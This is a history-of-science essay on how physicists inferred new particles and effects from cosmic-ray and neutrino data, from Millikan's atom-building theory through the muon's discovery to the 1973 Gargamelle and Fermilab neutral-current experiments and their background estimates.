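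Four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom. By today's masses the difference is 0.0287 atomic mass units, which is equivalent to 27 million electronvolts (MeV) by *E* = *mc*². An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt. Forming silicon from hydrogen would release about 226 MeV. If Millikan was right, the photons should have arrived with a few definite energies, and water should have absorbed the photons of each energy at a different rate.

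Millikan and his colleague G. Harvey Cameron sank electroscopes into mountain lakes to look for these rates. The number of photons of a single energy should fall with depth *x* as e<sup>−μ*x*</sup>, where μ is a constant. No single μ fitted the readings, so in 1928 they treated the readings as a sum of several such terms and chose constants of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04 per metre of water. Their theory gave 0.30 for the formation of helium, 0.080 for oxygen and nitrogen, and 0.041 for silicon.

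Millikan matched his data three times to within a few percent, even though he had the wrong particle, an incomplete law of absorption and a process that does not occur in space as he imagined it. According to Galison, many different sets of exponentials fit a smooth curve like this, so someone free to choose the segments can get almost any constants. Millikan and Cameron said they had found the bands "entirely without the guidance of any theory" and only then looked for an explanation, but they had already proposed atom-building in print in 1926. Millikan, a minister's son, also had religious reasons to like the idea, since new atoms would keep the universe from running down and leave the Creator "continually on the job".

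In February 1929 the theorist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote to Millikan that physicists had replaced the formula behind the match, and that the new one changed the predicted absorption by as much as 50 percent. Millikan replied that he was a little disappointed, but that the numerical fit was only part of the agreement. It is hard to see what result he would then have accepted as evidence against his claim.

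### Two counters and a block of metal

In 1929 Walther Bothe and Werner Kolhörster tested whether cosmic rays were charged particles. They placed a block of metal between two Geiger counters and watched for simultaneous discharges. A charged particle that crossed the block would set off both counters, but a photon would do so only if it happened to knock out an electron near each. The counters discharged together more often than chance would explain, so Bothe and Kolhörster concluded that the rays were mainly charged particles.

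The weak point was timing, since Bothe and Kolhörster had only the movements of two electroscopes to go by. If two counters fire at random *N*₁ and *N*₂ times a second, and the observer cannot tell apart events within a time τ of each other, chance alone produces about 2τ*N*₁*N*₂ coincidences a second. At five counts a second in each counter, that is one false coincidence every two seconds if τ is a hundredth of a second, and one every 200 seconds if τ is a ten-thousandth. Bruno Rossi, in Florence, built a vacuum-tube circuit that gave a pulse only when its counters fired together. He wired three counters to it and found particles that went through more than a metre of lead.

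In 1934 Millikan and his colleagues Carl Anderson, Seth Neddermeyer and William Pickering replied that a single photon could release electrons at several places along its path through the lead, so that some set off the upper counter and others the lower one. This proposed background would have produced the same coincidences with no particle crossing the lead.

Jabez Street at Harvard had repeated Rossi's counter work, so the criticism applied to him too. He decided that his group should learn to use cloud chambers. When the moist gas in a cloud chamber is suddenly expanded, droplets form along the path of any charged particle that has just passed through. Street and his student Edward Stevenson used the counters to trigger the expansion, so that they photographed the particles responsible for the coincidences. With 45 centimetres of lead in place, at least 90 percent of the coincidences came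 from single particles that had crossed the apparatus. Street and Stevenson called these particles electrons, as everyone did.

By then other evidence had also cast doubt on Millikan's theory that cosmic rays were photons. The earth's magnetic field turns away some of the charged particles that approach the equator but does not affect photons. Arthur Compton's survey of stations around the world found fewer rays at low latitudes, while Millikan's group had reported no difference.

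### How fast an electron should lose energy

Anderson had started on cosmic rays in 1930, when Millikan asked him to measure the electrons that the photons were supposed to knock out. He built a cloud chamber into a powerful magnet, which bends the path of a charged particle. A particle of momentum *p*, in MeV divided by the speed of light, follows a curve of radius *r* metres in a field of *B* tesla, with

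*p* = 300*Br*.

At 1.25 tesla, a particle with a momentum of 300 MeV/c curves with a radius of 80 centimetres. Positive and negative particles curve in opposite directions. Anderson expected electrons but found about as many positive particles as negative ones, which led him in 1932 to the positron, the electron's positive counterpart.

The droplets along a track show how heavily the particle ionised the gas, which depends on its charge and speed. Close to the speed of light, all particles with the electron's charge ionise a gas about equally. Anderson (1933), in *Cosmic-Ray Positive and Negative Electrons*, counted about 31 ion pairs per centimetre of air for positive and negative particles alike, and concluded that the great majority of the positive ones were positrons. Many of them must have been muons. The measurement excluded slow protons, but it could not distinguish a fast electron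 from a fast particle 200 times as heavy.

Energy loss in a solid could. An electron that passes close to an atomic nucleus swerves and gives off a photon. Hans Bethe and Walter Heitler calculated this loss in 1934 from quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles. At high energies an electron loses a fixed fraction of its energy in each unit of thickness, so on average

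*E* = *E*₀e<sup>−*x*/*X*</sup>,

where *X* is about half a centimetre in lead. Electrons also lose energy by ionising atoms, at a nearly constant 13 MeV per centimetre of lead. The two losses are equal at about 10 MeV, and at 300 MeV the radiation loss is about thirty times larger. An electron that enters a centimetre of lead with 300 MeV should therefore leave, on average, with about 40.

A heavy particle radiates less because the same electric force accelerates it less. The radiation varies as the square of the acceleration, so a particle with 200 times the electron's mass radiates 40,000 times less. Such a particle would lose only the 13 MeV and emerge from the lead with 287 MeV.

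At a conference in London in October 1934, Anderson and Neddermeyer reported that cosmic-ray particles above about 100 MeV lost much less energy than the formula required. Either the formula failed at high energies or the particles were not electrons. Protons were the obvious alternative, and some theorists favoured them. But if the particles were protons, some should have reached sea level slowly enough to leave heavy tracks, and Anderson and Neddermeyer did not find those tracks.

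Nearly everyone gave up the formula. Bethe said at the conference that the quantum theory apparently went wrong at energies around 100 MeV. Oppenheimer wrote in November that either the formulas were wrong or the rays had "some other and less absorbable component", and he chose the first explanation. Niels Bohr thought the results pointed to something fundamentally new in the theory of the electron.

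Theorists had reasons to expect the theory to break down at high energies. Above about 70 MeV an electron's quantum wavelength is smaller than the radius that classical physics assigns to it, and Bethe and Heitler had written that one should not expect ordinary quantum mechanics to hold there. The theory also gave infinite answers to some questions. In 1934 theorists accepted the first evidence of a breakdown, although it was thin, much as Einstein and de Haas had stopped looking for errors in 1915 when they reached the number they expected. Anderson told Bethe in June 1935 that his measurements were still very incomplete and could not show much about the formulas.

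### Showers become the ordinary case

Cloud chambers also recorded showers, bursts of many tracks that seemed to start from one place. In 1935 most physicists thought that the showers were what was strange and that the single penetrating tracks were ordinary electrons. Anderson and Neddermeyer privately spoke of "red" electrons, which lead absorbed, and "green" electrons, which passed through it. Street and Stevenson put figures on the difference in January 1936. A supposed electron picked at random from the cosmic rays produced a shower about 0.2% of the time, while an electron already in a shower did so almost 25% of the time.

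Carlson and Oppenheimer (1937), in *On Multiplicative Showers*, worked out what Bethe and Heitler's formulas implied for showers. A fast electron radiates a photon, the photon turns into an electron and a positron near a nucleus, and these radiate in turn. Each step turns one ray into two and has roughly an even chance of happening within one unit of thickness, which is about half a centimetre of lead. After *t* units there are about 2<sup>*t*</sup> rays, about half of them charged.

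The charged ones lose energy by ionisation, at a rate β of 6.5 MeV per unit in lead. The shower dies out at the thickness *T* where these losses have used up the starting energy *E*₀:

½β ∫₀<sup>*T*</sup> 2<sup>*t*</sup> d*t* = *E*₀, so that β2<sup>*T*</sup> ≈ 2*E*₀ ln 2.

A shower of 30 particles needs a *T* of about 5 (2⁵ is 32), which is a little over two centimetres of lead. By the same equation, the electron that started it had about 140 MeV. Experimenters had found that small showers were most frequent under about that much lead and bursts of 1,000 particles under about twice as much, as the formula predicts (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Carlson and Oppenheimer then replaced this rough argument with equations for the average number of electrons and photons at each depth and energy.

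A long chain of ordinary events could produce a shower without any new physics. But the same formulas implied that 20 centimetres of lead should absorb practically all electrons and photons with energies below 100,000 MeV. Particles were passing through 45 centimetres of lead, and through a metre in Rossi's experiment. Carlson and Oppenheimer wrote that if the formulas were right, these were "particles not previously known to physics".

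In 1935 a physicist looking for something new would have studied showers and treated the single tracks as background. After Carlson and Oppenheimer's paper, the same physicist would study the single tracks and use the showers as a sample of known electrons. The readings had not changed, but theory now explained the showers, which were complicated, and left the simple-looking single tracks unexplained.

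The calculation alone did not settle the matter. Carlson and Oppenheimer said that anyone who accepted their account of showers had to accept a second component that it did not cover. Homi Bhabha and Heitler had independently calculated the growth of showers, with very similar results, but unlike Carlson and Oppenheimer they thought that electrons and photons from very energetic primary rays could make up most of the radiation at sea level. To decide between the possibilities, someone had to show that electrons obeyed the formula at the same energies at which the penetrating particles did not.

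### A centimetre of platinum

Anderson and Neddermeyer had been working towards this since 1935. They needed more electrons of a few hundred MeV than reach sea level, so they took their magnet to Pike's Peak in Colorado, 4,300 metres up, and spent the summer there. In June 1936 they concluded that either the theory failed above about 1,000 MeV or the high-energy particles were not electrons.

The following spring they ruled out the first possibility. Neddermeyer and Anderson (1937), in *Note on the nature of cosmic-ray particles*, reported that shower particles crossing 0.35 centimetres of lead lost about half their energy on average, with individual losses ranging from almost none of the energy to all of it. The formula gives an average loss of 1 − e<sup>−0.7</sup>, or 0.50. The loss rose in proportion to the energy, up to about 400 MeV, as Bethe and Heitler had calculated.

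Neddermeyer and Anderson then measured the curvature of tracks above and below a centimetre of platinum, in which an electron should lose more than 95 percent of its energy on average. Particles in showers lost large fractions of their energy, while most single particles lost little or none, even at the same momentum. A few particles seemed to gain energy, which they attributed to measurement scatter and to particles travelling upwards.

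This was a much better argument than the one of 1934. A theory that fails at high energy should fail for all electrons of that energy, but here some particles obeyed it while others of the same charge and momentum did not. The comparison would have shown two kinds of particle even without Bethe and Heitler's formula, though it did depend on how the particles were sorted. The particles that arrived with others are a better test than those that set off showers in the platinum, which Neddermeyer and Anderson's diagram also marks. The latter add little, because a particle that starts a shower must already have lost the energy that went into it.

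Neddermeyer and Anderson considered two explanations. Electrons might have some unknown property, besides charge and mass, that kept them from radiating, or there might be particles heavier than the electron and much lighter than the proton. They thought the second was the better working hypothesis, because quantum theory describes an electron by its charge and mass alone.

Anderson had come to believe in such particles earlier. In *Interview of Carl Anderson* (Weiner, 1966), he recalled that some tracks from Pike's Peak already seemed to come from a particle of intermediate mass. He and Neddermeyer argued in their 1936 paper that the particles were neither electrons nor protons, but he said they deliberately left out the conclusion that the mass was intermediate. They published it once they had new measurements of how electrons lose energy, which he regarded as the key to the question. He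 was speaking thirty years later, but his account fits the order of the papers.

### Six centimetres of lead

Street and Stevenson reached the same conclusion within weeks, with different evidence. First, Lewis Fussell, a student from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked with them, photographed showers in plates as thin as 0.07 centimetres and confirmed that the showers grew as Carlson and Oppenheimer had described. Street and Stevenson then put one cloud chamber above another, with lead and counters between. The upper chamber, in a magnetic field of about 7,000 gauss, measured each particle's momentum and showed whether it came alone. The counters registered whether it got through the lead, and the lower chamber showed whether it produced a shower.

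Far more particles came through six centimetres of lead than electrons could account for. Six centimetres is about twelve of Carlson and Oppenheimer's units, and an electron crossing that much lead would on average keep about six millionths of its energy.

The momentum excluded protons. Because protons are heavy, one with a momentum of 400, in the units used above, would be slow, with a kinetic energy of only about 80 MeV, and would stop in about a centimetre of lead. A particle with 200 times the electron's mass and the same momentum would have about 310 MeV and lose about 80 MeV in the six centimetres of lead. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Physicists Trap New Cosmic Corpuscle* summarised the reasoning for students in May 1937: electrons would not get through the lead and neutrons have no charge, so the particles had to be something new. This is the "Sherlock Holmes strategy" again, but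 supported by a measured mass range.

In the autumn Street and Stevenson added a photograph of a particle near the end of its path. A particle ionises more heavily as it slows, so they could estimate its mass from the density and curvature of its track. The result was about 130 times the electron's mass. According to lecture slides from Berkeley Lab, the gap between this and the true value of 207 came from uncertainty in the count of ions.

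The photograph is a golden event, a single record so clear that some physicists accept it as proof. Wendell Furry, a Harvard theorist who advised Street, took a copy to England, where it impressed audiences. The photograph convinced most theorists but not Street, who told Galison that he had only one or two such pictures and that "anything can happen once". Street considered the range measurement the soundest evidence, though he admitted that one had to study the subject to appreciate it.

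Galison traces this to training. Street had learned physics with counters and wanted large numbers of events. Anderson and Millikan distrusted counter statistics and trusted clear tracks that they could measure one by one. The contrast holds for what each man accepted as proof, but less well for the equipment he used. Galison says this distrust led Anderson to avoid counters in his own work, but Anderson told Weiner that his group started building a counter trigger for the chamber as soon as they read that Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini had made one in England. Perhaps he was willing to use counters to trigger photographs, but still relied on the tracks for evidence.

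### Whether Yukawa prompted the discovery

In 1935 Hideki Yukawa proposed that protons and neutrons attract one another by exchanging a particle. In quantum theory, the reach *r* of such a force depends on the particle's mass *m* through *r* = *ħ*/*mc*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *c* is the speed of light. A reach of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres gives a mass of about 100 MeV/*c*², or 200 electron masses.

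This looks so much like a prediction of the muon that physicists sometimes describe it as one. In the talk *The Twilight of Falsification*, Pronskikh claims that physicists mistook muon tracks for electron tracks until Yukawa's idea made it possible to recognise them.

The evidence is against this. Anderson told Weiner that he had not heard of Yukawa's prediction until after the 1937 paper. *Note on the Nature of Cosmic-Ray Particles* (Oppenheimer, 1937), a letter by Oppenheimer and Robert Serber dated 1 June, is better evidence because it was written at the time. It starts from the two experiments and then turns to Yukawa. Oppenheimer and Serber found his theory artificial in its details and denied that it could "serve as any argument whatever for the existence of the particles".

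Quantum electrodynamics led physicists to the muon by predicting how electrons should behave. Yukawa's theory mattered afterwards. According to Galison, it made the new particle much easier for other physicists to accept by giving it a theoretical role. The popular story that credits Yukawa therefore has some truth as an account of acceptance, but the muon's discoverers did not need his theory.

### A particle without an identity

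By the summer of 1937, experiments had established little about the penetrating particles except that they were neither electrons nor protons. Oppenheimer and Serber noted that the cloud-chamber evidence was equally consistent with a wide range of masses, and *Trail's End*, a Time report from about 1938, gave calculated masses of 110 to 400 times that of the electron. In December 1938, The Harvard Crimson's *The Scientific Scrapbook* called the particle "X" and predicted that nobody would ever identify it, since it was too big to be an electron and too small to be a proton.

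Two agreements with Yukawa's theory persuaded most physicists that the cosmic-ray particle was the one he had predicted. Its mass was about right. The theory also required the particle to decay, and in 1938 and 1939 measurements at different altitudes indicated that the cosmic-ray particles were decaying in flight at about the expected rate. Laboratory experiments during the war confirmed the decay. Both agreements were real, but a different particle could also have a mass in that range and decay.

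Yukawa's particle carries the force that holds a nucleus together, so a nucleus should absorb it readily. Marcello Conversi, Ettore Pancini and Oreste Piccioni, working in Rome, showed in a 1947 paper that the cosmic-ray particle interacted with nuclei far too weakly to be Yukawa's. In the same year Cecil Powell's group in Bristol found a second, slightly heavier particle in cosmic rays, which interacts strongly and decays into the first. Inference's *A Brief History of the Muon* identifies this heavier particle, now called the pion, as Yukawa's.

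Rossi's measurements had already given a clue that the muon was not Yukawa's particle. His particles had gone through a metre of lead, and a particle that nuclei readily absorb would seldom get that far. Physicists had used this to argue that the muon was not an electron, but for ten years few asked whether it also meant that the muon was not Yukawa's particle.

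## Weak neutral currents: two teams and two backgrounds, 1972 to 1974

Physicists recorded neutral-current events for most of a decade before anyone accepted one. As with the muon, they first attributed what they saw to something already known. This time that explanation was right for some of the events, so the experimenters had to work out how many.

A neutrino has no electric charge, so it leaves no track. It also does not feel the strong force that binds nuclei, and physicists can detect it only when it hits something. When a neutrino of the kind used in these experiments strikes a nucleus, it usually turns into a muon, and the collision produces a spray of hadrons, particles that feel the strong force, such as protons, neutrons and pions. This is a charged-current event. In a neutral-current event the neutrino strikes the nucleus and leaves as a neutrino, so the detector records a spray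 of hadrons with no visible incoming particle and no muon.

A neutron can produce the same picture, because it also leaves no track and makes hadrons but no muon when it hits a nucleus. According to *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025), neutrino experiments of the 1960s often recorded hadrons alone, and physicists attributed them to neutrons that neutrinos had knocked out of the shielding. That was a sensible guess, since every neutrino beam produces such neutrons. In 1973 physicists began to interpret these pictures differently. Franklin reports that the sociologist Andrew Pickering held that the discovery was only this change in interpretation.

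### Why physicists expected none

The main evidence against neutral currents came from kaons, unstable hadrons with a property called strangeness. If neutral currents were as strong as charged ones, a kaon should often decay into a pion, a neutrino and an antineutrino. Experimenters looked for this decay and others like it and found almost none. David Cline of Wisconsin and Alfred Mann of Pennsylvania, who later ran the Fermilab experiment with Carlo Rubbia of Harvard, had both set upper limits on the rates of such decays, in some cases below one decay in a million. According to Europhysics News, physicists widely believed by the early 1960s that neutral currents of comparable strength to charged ones could not exist.

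All of these decays change strangeness. Decays that preserve it were no use, because the electromagnetic force swamps any weak neutral current in them. The limits therefore covered only neutral currents that change strangeness, and physicists extended the conclusion to the rest because they knew of no reason to treat them differently. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani supplied a reason by proposing a fourth quark (quarks are the constituents of hadrons) that would suppress the strangeness-changing currents. Few experimenters took notice. As late as August 1973, when someone asked George Myatt of the CERN team how the new results could fit the kaon limits, he called the limits "a major obstacle" to theories that predicted neutral currents.

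One earlier experiment had looked for neutral currents that preserve strangeness. In 1964 a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reported that neutrinos bounced off protons without changing charge less than 3 percent as often as they underwent the corresponding charged-current reaction. The accepted figure is now about 12 percent. CERN Courier's *Neutral currents* (2003), a first-person account evidently by Donald Perkins, who worked on both this experiment and the later one, attributes the low limit to a book-keeping error. Michel Paty, a graduate student, found the error and gave a limit of 20 percent in his thesis. The group meant to publish a correction, but there seemed to be little interest, so it waited for its next run, which came more than two years late. The correction did not appear until 1970. Helmut Faissner of Aachen was harsher, attributing the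 group's failure to see the effect to "mental blocking, by theoretical prejudice, and experimental mischief".

Earlier searches may also have compared energies incorrectly. In a charged-current event the detector measures the energy of both the muon and the hadrons, but in a neutral-current event the neutrino carries its share away undetected. Suppose that the number of neutrino interactions above an energy *E* falls as 1/*E*², and that the hadrons always get half the energy. If an experimenter keeps only events with more than 1 GeV (1,000 MeV) of visible energy, a charged-current event needs a neutrino above 1 GeV, but a neutral-current event needs one above 2 GeV. Only a quarter as many interactions occur above 2 GeV as above 1 GeV, so a true neutral-to-charged ratio of 0.24 would look like 0.06.

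Theorists changed their minds sooner than experimenters. Steven Weinberg in 1967 and Abdus Salam in 1968 proposed a theory that joined the weak and electromagnetic forces and required a neutral carrier of the weak force. It was one theory among many until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft proved that it was renormalizable, meaning that physicists could calculate with it to any accuracy from a limited set of measured constants. In November 1971 three theorists explained this to the experimenters at CERN, and Weinberg telephoned Rubbia and urged him to search for neutral currents. Around the end of 1972 Emmanuel Paschos and Lincoln Wolfenstein calculated that the ratio of neutral-current to charged-current events should be above 0.18.

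Neither experiment had been designed to find neutral currents. The CERN team ranked them eighth among its priorities in 1968. The Fermilab detector, as first proposed, could not have found them, because its electronics recorded an event only if a muon came out.

### What counted as an event in Gargamelle

André Lagarrigue of Orsay led the team that built Gargamelle, a bubble chamber at CERN almost five metres long. A bubble chamber holds a liquid on the point of boiling, and bubbles form along the path of any charged particle. Gargamelle held heavy freon, so most hadrons collided with a nucleus before they could leave, and the physicists could recognise them by the collision. Muons usually went straight through. Seven laboratories shared the film. According to *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025), this was the first large international collaboration, with 55 physicists, and its size made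 people suspicious.

The chamber sat inside copper coils and an iron yoke, behind an iron shield. The group counted events in about five tons of freon, which weighed far less than the metal around it. Neutrinos also struck that metal and knocked out neutrons, which entered the chamber. Jean-Pierre Vialle of Orsay recalled that the group noticed events without muons in the first photographs, in 1971, and thought them curious because they looked like neutron collisions but were "much too energetic".

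To separate the two, the group had to apply the same rules to every photograph. *Observation of neutrino-like interactions without muon or electron* (Hasert, Kabe and colleagues, 1973) gives these rules. The group counted an event only if it began within a central region of three cubic metres, away from the walls. If any track could possibly have been a muon, they classed the event as charged-current, even if the track was probably a pion. They required the hadrons to carry more than 1 GeV, since most neutrons had less. They applied this cut to the hadrons alone in both classes of event, which avoided the energy trap. They reported the ratio of the two classes rather than the number of either, so that errors in the strength of the beam would largely cancel.

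The muon rule was biased against the effect the group was looking for, which made a positive result more credible. Applying it took a great deal of work. Physicists met over huge enlargements of the photographs and argued about each candidate, and their lists contain many entries such as "OUT possible μ" and "OUT cosmic [ray]".

In mid-March 1973 the CERN and Orsay groups counted 130 neutral-current candidates and 551 charged-current events in the neutrino beam, a ratio of 0.24, and 83 candidates and 191 charged-current events in the antineutrino beam, a ratio of 0.43. Both ratios were consistent with Weinberg's theory. But the candidates included neutron events that had passed the cuts, and nobody yet knew how many.

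### A flat distribution that proved too little

The obvious test was to look at where the events occurred. A fast neutron travels on average about 90 centimetres through the freon before it collides, and the counting region was four metres long. If neutrons came in at the front, only about one in 85 would reach the far end, so the events they caused should have been concentrated near the front. Neutrinos hardly ever collide, so the events they cause should be spread evenly. The candidates were spread evenly, like the charged-current events. Paul Musset of CERN had based his talk in New York in January 1973 almost entirely on this evidence.

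At a tense meeting in March, as CERN Courier recounts, Jack Fry and Dieter Haidt raised two objections that showed this argument was not enough. First, the group had assumed that neutrons could enter only through the front of the chamber. The neutrino beam was wide, so neutrinos also struck the coils along the chamber's whole length, and neutrons from the coils would come in from the side and be spread evenly too. Second, a fast neutron that hits a nucleus in the shield often passes much of its energy to another neutron or proton, which carries on, so a cascade can reach much further than 90 centimetres.

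### Counting neutrons from the ones with known parents

Older chambers, including the 1.2-metre CERN chamber, had been too small to measure the neutron background. Gargamelle was long enough for a single photograph to show a neutrino striking a nucleus and releasing a neutron, and that neutron striking a second nucleus. The group called these associated events. In them, the physicists knew that a neutron had made the muonless spray because they could see where the neutron came from. They found 15 in the neutrino film and 12 in the antineutrino film.

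André Rousset of CERN used these events to estimate the neutrons whose origin nobody could see. Let *AS* be the number of associated events, *B* the number of neutron events that began with an unseen neutrino interaction outside, and *N* the total number of neutron events in the counting region. Then

*N* = *B* + *AS*.

Rousset assumed that neutrons and neutrinos were in balance, with the beam producing neutrons at the same rate inside the region and around it. The region then gains as many neutrons from outside as it loses, so the number of neutron collisions in it equals the number of suitable neutrons produced in it. If the region contains *N*<sub>ν</sub> neutrino interactions, and each gives on average α neutrons energetic enough to imitate a neutral-current event,

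*N* = α*N*<sub>ν</sub>.

Only some of the neutrons produced in the region collide before they leave it. If the average probability is *p*,

*AS* = α*N*<sub>ν</sub>*p*.

Dividing the last equation by the one before gives *AS*/*N* = *p*, and therefore

*B*/*AS* = 1/*p* − 1.

The strength of the beam and the number of neutrons per interaction, which were hard to know, have both cancelled.

A neutron that starts a distance *L* from the far end collides before it leaves with probability 1 − e<sup>−*L*/λ</sup>, where λ is its average path. Averaging over a region of length *D* gives

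*p* = 1 − (λ/*D*)(1 − e<sup>−*D*/λ</sup>).

With λ = 0.9 metres and *D* = 4 metres, *p* is 0.78 and *B*/*AS* is 0.29, so the 15 associated events in the neutrino film imply about 4 neutrons of unseen origin. But Hasert and colleagues had 102 candidates. For neutrons to account for all of them, *B*/*AS* would have to be 6.8. That requires a *p* of 0.13, which means a neutron would travel about 14 metres through freon on average before it collided.

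This version is too simple, because neutrons also leave by the sides and travel in cascades. The CERN Courier account gives a rough way to include the cascades. Neutrons that enter from the front come from a layer of shield as thick as the distance over which the cascade dies out, about 300 grams per square centimetre (a unit that lets physicists compare iron with freon). The associated neutrons come from the length of the chamber less the distance needed for a collision, 600 − 135 = 465 in the same units. The ratio of 300 to 465 is about 0.65, and Perkins quotes 0.7. Accounting for Fry and Haidt's objection therefore more than doubled the estimated background, to about 10 events out of 102. Neutrons could explain all of the candidates only if the layer were about ten times thicker.

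According to Galison, many of the experimenters found Rousset's argument especially convincing because it was simple and they could easily refine it. The published paper covers it in a few lines and gives a cautious limit, *B*/*AS* < 1.0. Even that limit allows at most 15 neutrons among the 102 candidates.

### The Monte Carlo programs

The published case relied on a Monte Carlo calculation, a computer program that follows many simulated particles and picks each collision at random according to known probabilities. Groups at CERN and Orsay wrote separate programs. *The Discovery of Weak Neutral Currents* (Haidt, 2015) describes the one that Haidt and Fry built. It started neutrons in the surrounding metal in proportion to the neutrino beam, whose shape the team had measured from muons in the shield. It took the neutrons' energies and directions from events in the chamber.

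The cascades looked almost impossible to calculate because a single collision can produce many kinds of particle. Fry and Haidt realised that they needed to follow only the protons and neutrons, since pions and kaons could not make fast neutrons. The only other thing they needed to know was how much of its energy a proton or neutron keeps in a collision, which earlier experiments had measured. The program had no parameters that they could adjust to get the answer they wanted.

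The program was ready by early July 1973. Haidt and his colleagues first assumed that neutrons had caused every candidate, the case most favourable to neutrons, and used the candidates' energies to work out what neutrons the shield must be producing. The program then predicted a *B*/*AS* of 1 ± 0.3. But if neutrons had caused all 102 candidates, with 15 associated events the ratio should have been 6.8, so the assumption contradicted itself. With more realistic energies and angles, the program gave 0.7 ± 0.3. When colleagues then proposed changes to the treatment of cascades, Haidt could run each one and show them the result.

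The group also considered smaller backgrounds. Events caused by cosmic rays should have come mostly from above, but the observed events showed no difference between up and down, and 15,000 pictures of cosmic rays contained no event that passed the cuts. A slow muon that stopped in the freon could look like a proton, and the group estimated that such muons accounted for 0 ± 5 events. Neutrons from the proton target should have been equally common in both beams, but the event rate in the neutrino run was four times that in the antineutrino run.

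After subtracting the neutron background and correcting for the mixture of particles in each beam, Hasert and colleagues reported ratios of 0.21 ± 0.03 for neutrinos and 0.45 ± 0.09 for antineutrinos, with statistical errors only. Their title did not include the words "neutral current", and they acknowledged that some other penetrating particle might be responsible.

### One electron at Aachen

A neutrino can also bounce off an electron. The photograph then shows a single electron starting inside the liquid and travelling along the beam, with nothing else nearby. This reaction is more than a hundred times rarer than collisions with nuclei, but almost nothing else looks like it.

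Around New Year 1973, a scanner at Aachen recorded such a picture as a muon and a photon. Franz-Josef Hasert, a research student who was checking the scanners' work, saw that the track belonged to an electron. He showed the picture to his deputy group leader, who took it to Faissner, and Faissner flew to England to show Perkins. The main background came from electron neutrinos, which made up less than 1 percent of the beam. An electron neutrino can turn a neutron into a proton and produce an electron. If the proton is too slow to leave a track, only the electron shows.

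Hasert, Faissner and colleagues (1973), in *Search for elastic muon-neutrino electron scattering*, estimated the background from electron neutrinos by counting the equivalent events from muon neutrinos, which produce a muon instead of an electron. Among 450 such events, 3 had no visible proton and a muon close to the beam direction. Scanners found only about half of all single muons, so the true number was nearer 6, or 1.3 percent. Applying this percentage to the electron neutrinos in the neutrino film gave 0.3 expected background events. Electron neutrinos were ten times scarcer in the antineutrino film, where the expected background was 0.03 ± 0.02 events. The Aachen electron came from the antineutrino film, and the group put the chance that it was background at less than 3 percent.

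This was a golden event, and people trained on bubble chambers treated it as one. Faissner reminded Lagarrigue that he had once said a single clear electron would settle a similar question. Lagarrigue told the Aachen group to keep studying the background, and the paper did not go out until July. Perkins was convinced at once, but he later admitted that he would have been less confident had he known that the group would find only two more such events in fourteen times as much film. At that rate, the first 100,000 pictures had roughly a one in five chance of containing any. The three events are still hard to attribute to background, which should have contributed about 0.14 events, but Perkins thought that three could hardly establish a new process.

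The electron's main effect was on morale. Until January 1973 only a few members had made neutral currents their priority. In February Rousset asked CERN for two more runs of a million pictures each and cited the electron among his reasons. *Neutrino Interactions* (2008) is right that the electron "was not the discovery channel".

### Which evidence counted, and why July

The team had disagreed since 1972 about where to look. Charles Baltay and Donald Cundy preferred electrons, because the background was small and theorists could calculate the rate exactly. Perkins told a conference in September 1972 that the most definitive evidence had to come from electron reactions, since nobody understood the strong force well enough to interpret hadrons. Musset, Antonino Pullia and Lagarrigue worked on the hadrons, which offered hundreds of events but a serious background. Several doubters of the hadron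 search had worked on the earlier CERN experiments and knew how hard it was to subtract the neutron background.

Even within the hadron group, people were convinced by different evidence. Some trusted the spatial distribution and the associated events, some Rousset's balance, and some the Monte Carlo programs. Others were not convinced until they understood the cascades, or whether neutral kaons could be surviving further than expected. Vialle remembered Lagarrigue coming into his office almost every day with a new background. Ettore Fiorini of Milan became very worried about kaons only days before the announcement, then wrote to say he had satisfied himself.

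Early in July, Rubbia, who also had a post at CERN, let it be known that his American team was close behind. On 17 July he wrote to Lagarrigue that it had about a hundred unambiguous events, and suggested that each group mention the other's work. Lagarrigue declined. Musset announced the result in a seminar on 19 July, and the group sent off its paper on 23 July. Many participants told Galison that the news from America had pushed the group to publish when it was already leaning that way. Cundy, for one, did not think the paper convincing enough yet.

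Haidt's account of July leaves out the rivals. In it, the background program is ready at the start of the month and the collaboration is convinced by the end. This is compatible with the version that includes the rivals. Rivalry seems to have determined the week of publication, since the group might otherwise have kept checking into the autumn, but it was not part of the argument for the result. It could easily have done harm. The rivals had apparently found the same thing using a different detector with a different background, which was some evidence for the result, but within four months they no longer believed it. Lagarrigue's decision to publish without their result looks wise in hindsight.

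### Muons that escaped at Fermilab

Experiment 1A (E1A) ran at the new Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago, using neutrinos with about ten times the energy of CERN's. Its team came from Harvard, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Fermilab. In the front of the detector, neutrinos struck tanks of oil that gave off light in proportion to the energy of the hadrons, and spark chambers between the tanks showed the tracks as lines of sparks. Behind the tanks, thick blocks of magnetised iron stopped hadrons but let muons through, and more spark chambers detected the muons. A muon there meant a charged-current event.

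This team worried much less about neutrons than about muons. A muon that came out at a wide angle would miss the iron, and the event would look muonless. After Weinberg's call, Larry Sulak, a young assistant professor at Harvard, built electronics that recorded any event with enough hadron energy, and muonless events turned up almost at once. Mann later said that the team first thought muons were somehow escaping, and that neutral currents were "the last conclusion we came to".

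In the spring of 1973 Sulak and several undergraduates went through the film frame by frame while two Monte Carlo programs estimated how many muons should have escaped. More events lacked muons than these estimates could account for. The team's first draft, which Sulak hand-delivered to the editor of *Physical Review Letters* on 3 August, gave a ratio of 0.42 ± 0.08. New data at higher energy lowered the ratio, and in September the team revised it to 0.29 ± 0.09.

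The revised paper also claimed an effect of 5.2 standard deviations, which puzzled readers because the measured ratio, 0.29, was only about three times its uncertainty, 0.09. The 5.2 measured how unlikely so many muonless events would be if there were no neutral currents. Rubbia and Sulak thought this was what mattered. Both referees disagreed and recommended against publication until the team used the more cautious figure and clarified its treatment of wide-angle muons. Neither figure accounted for a background that nobody had included.

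### A rebuilt detector and a vanishing signal

Cline and Mann were not satisfied either. Some of the new data showed almost no effect, Cline had spent years finding that neutral currents were absent, and Mann thought the team could quickly redo the whole experiment in a better way. So in September they rebuilt the detector to catch the wide-angle muons. They enlarged the spark chambers and turned one near the front into a muon detector. They put a 13-inch steel plate in front of it to keep hadrons out. The iron previously used for this was four feet thick.

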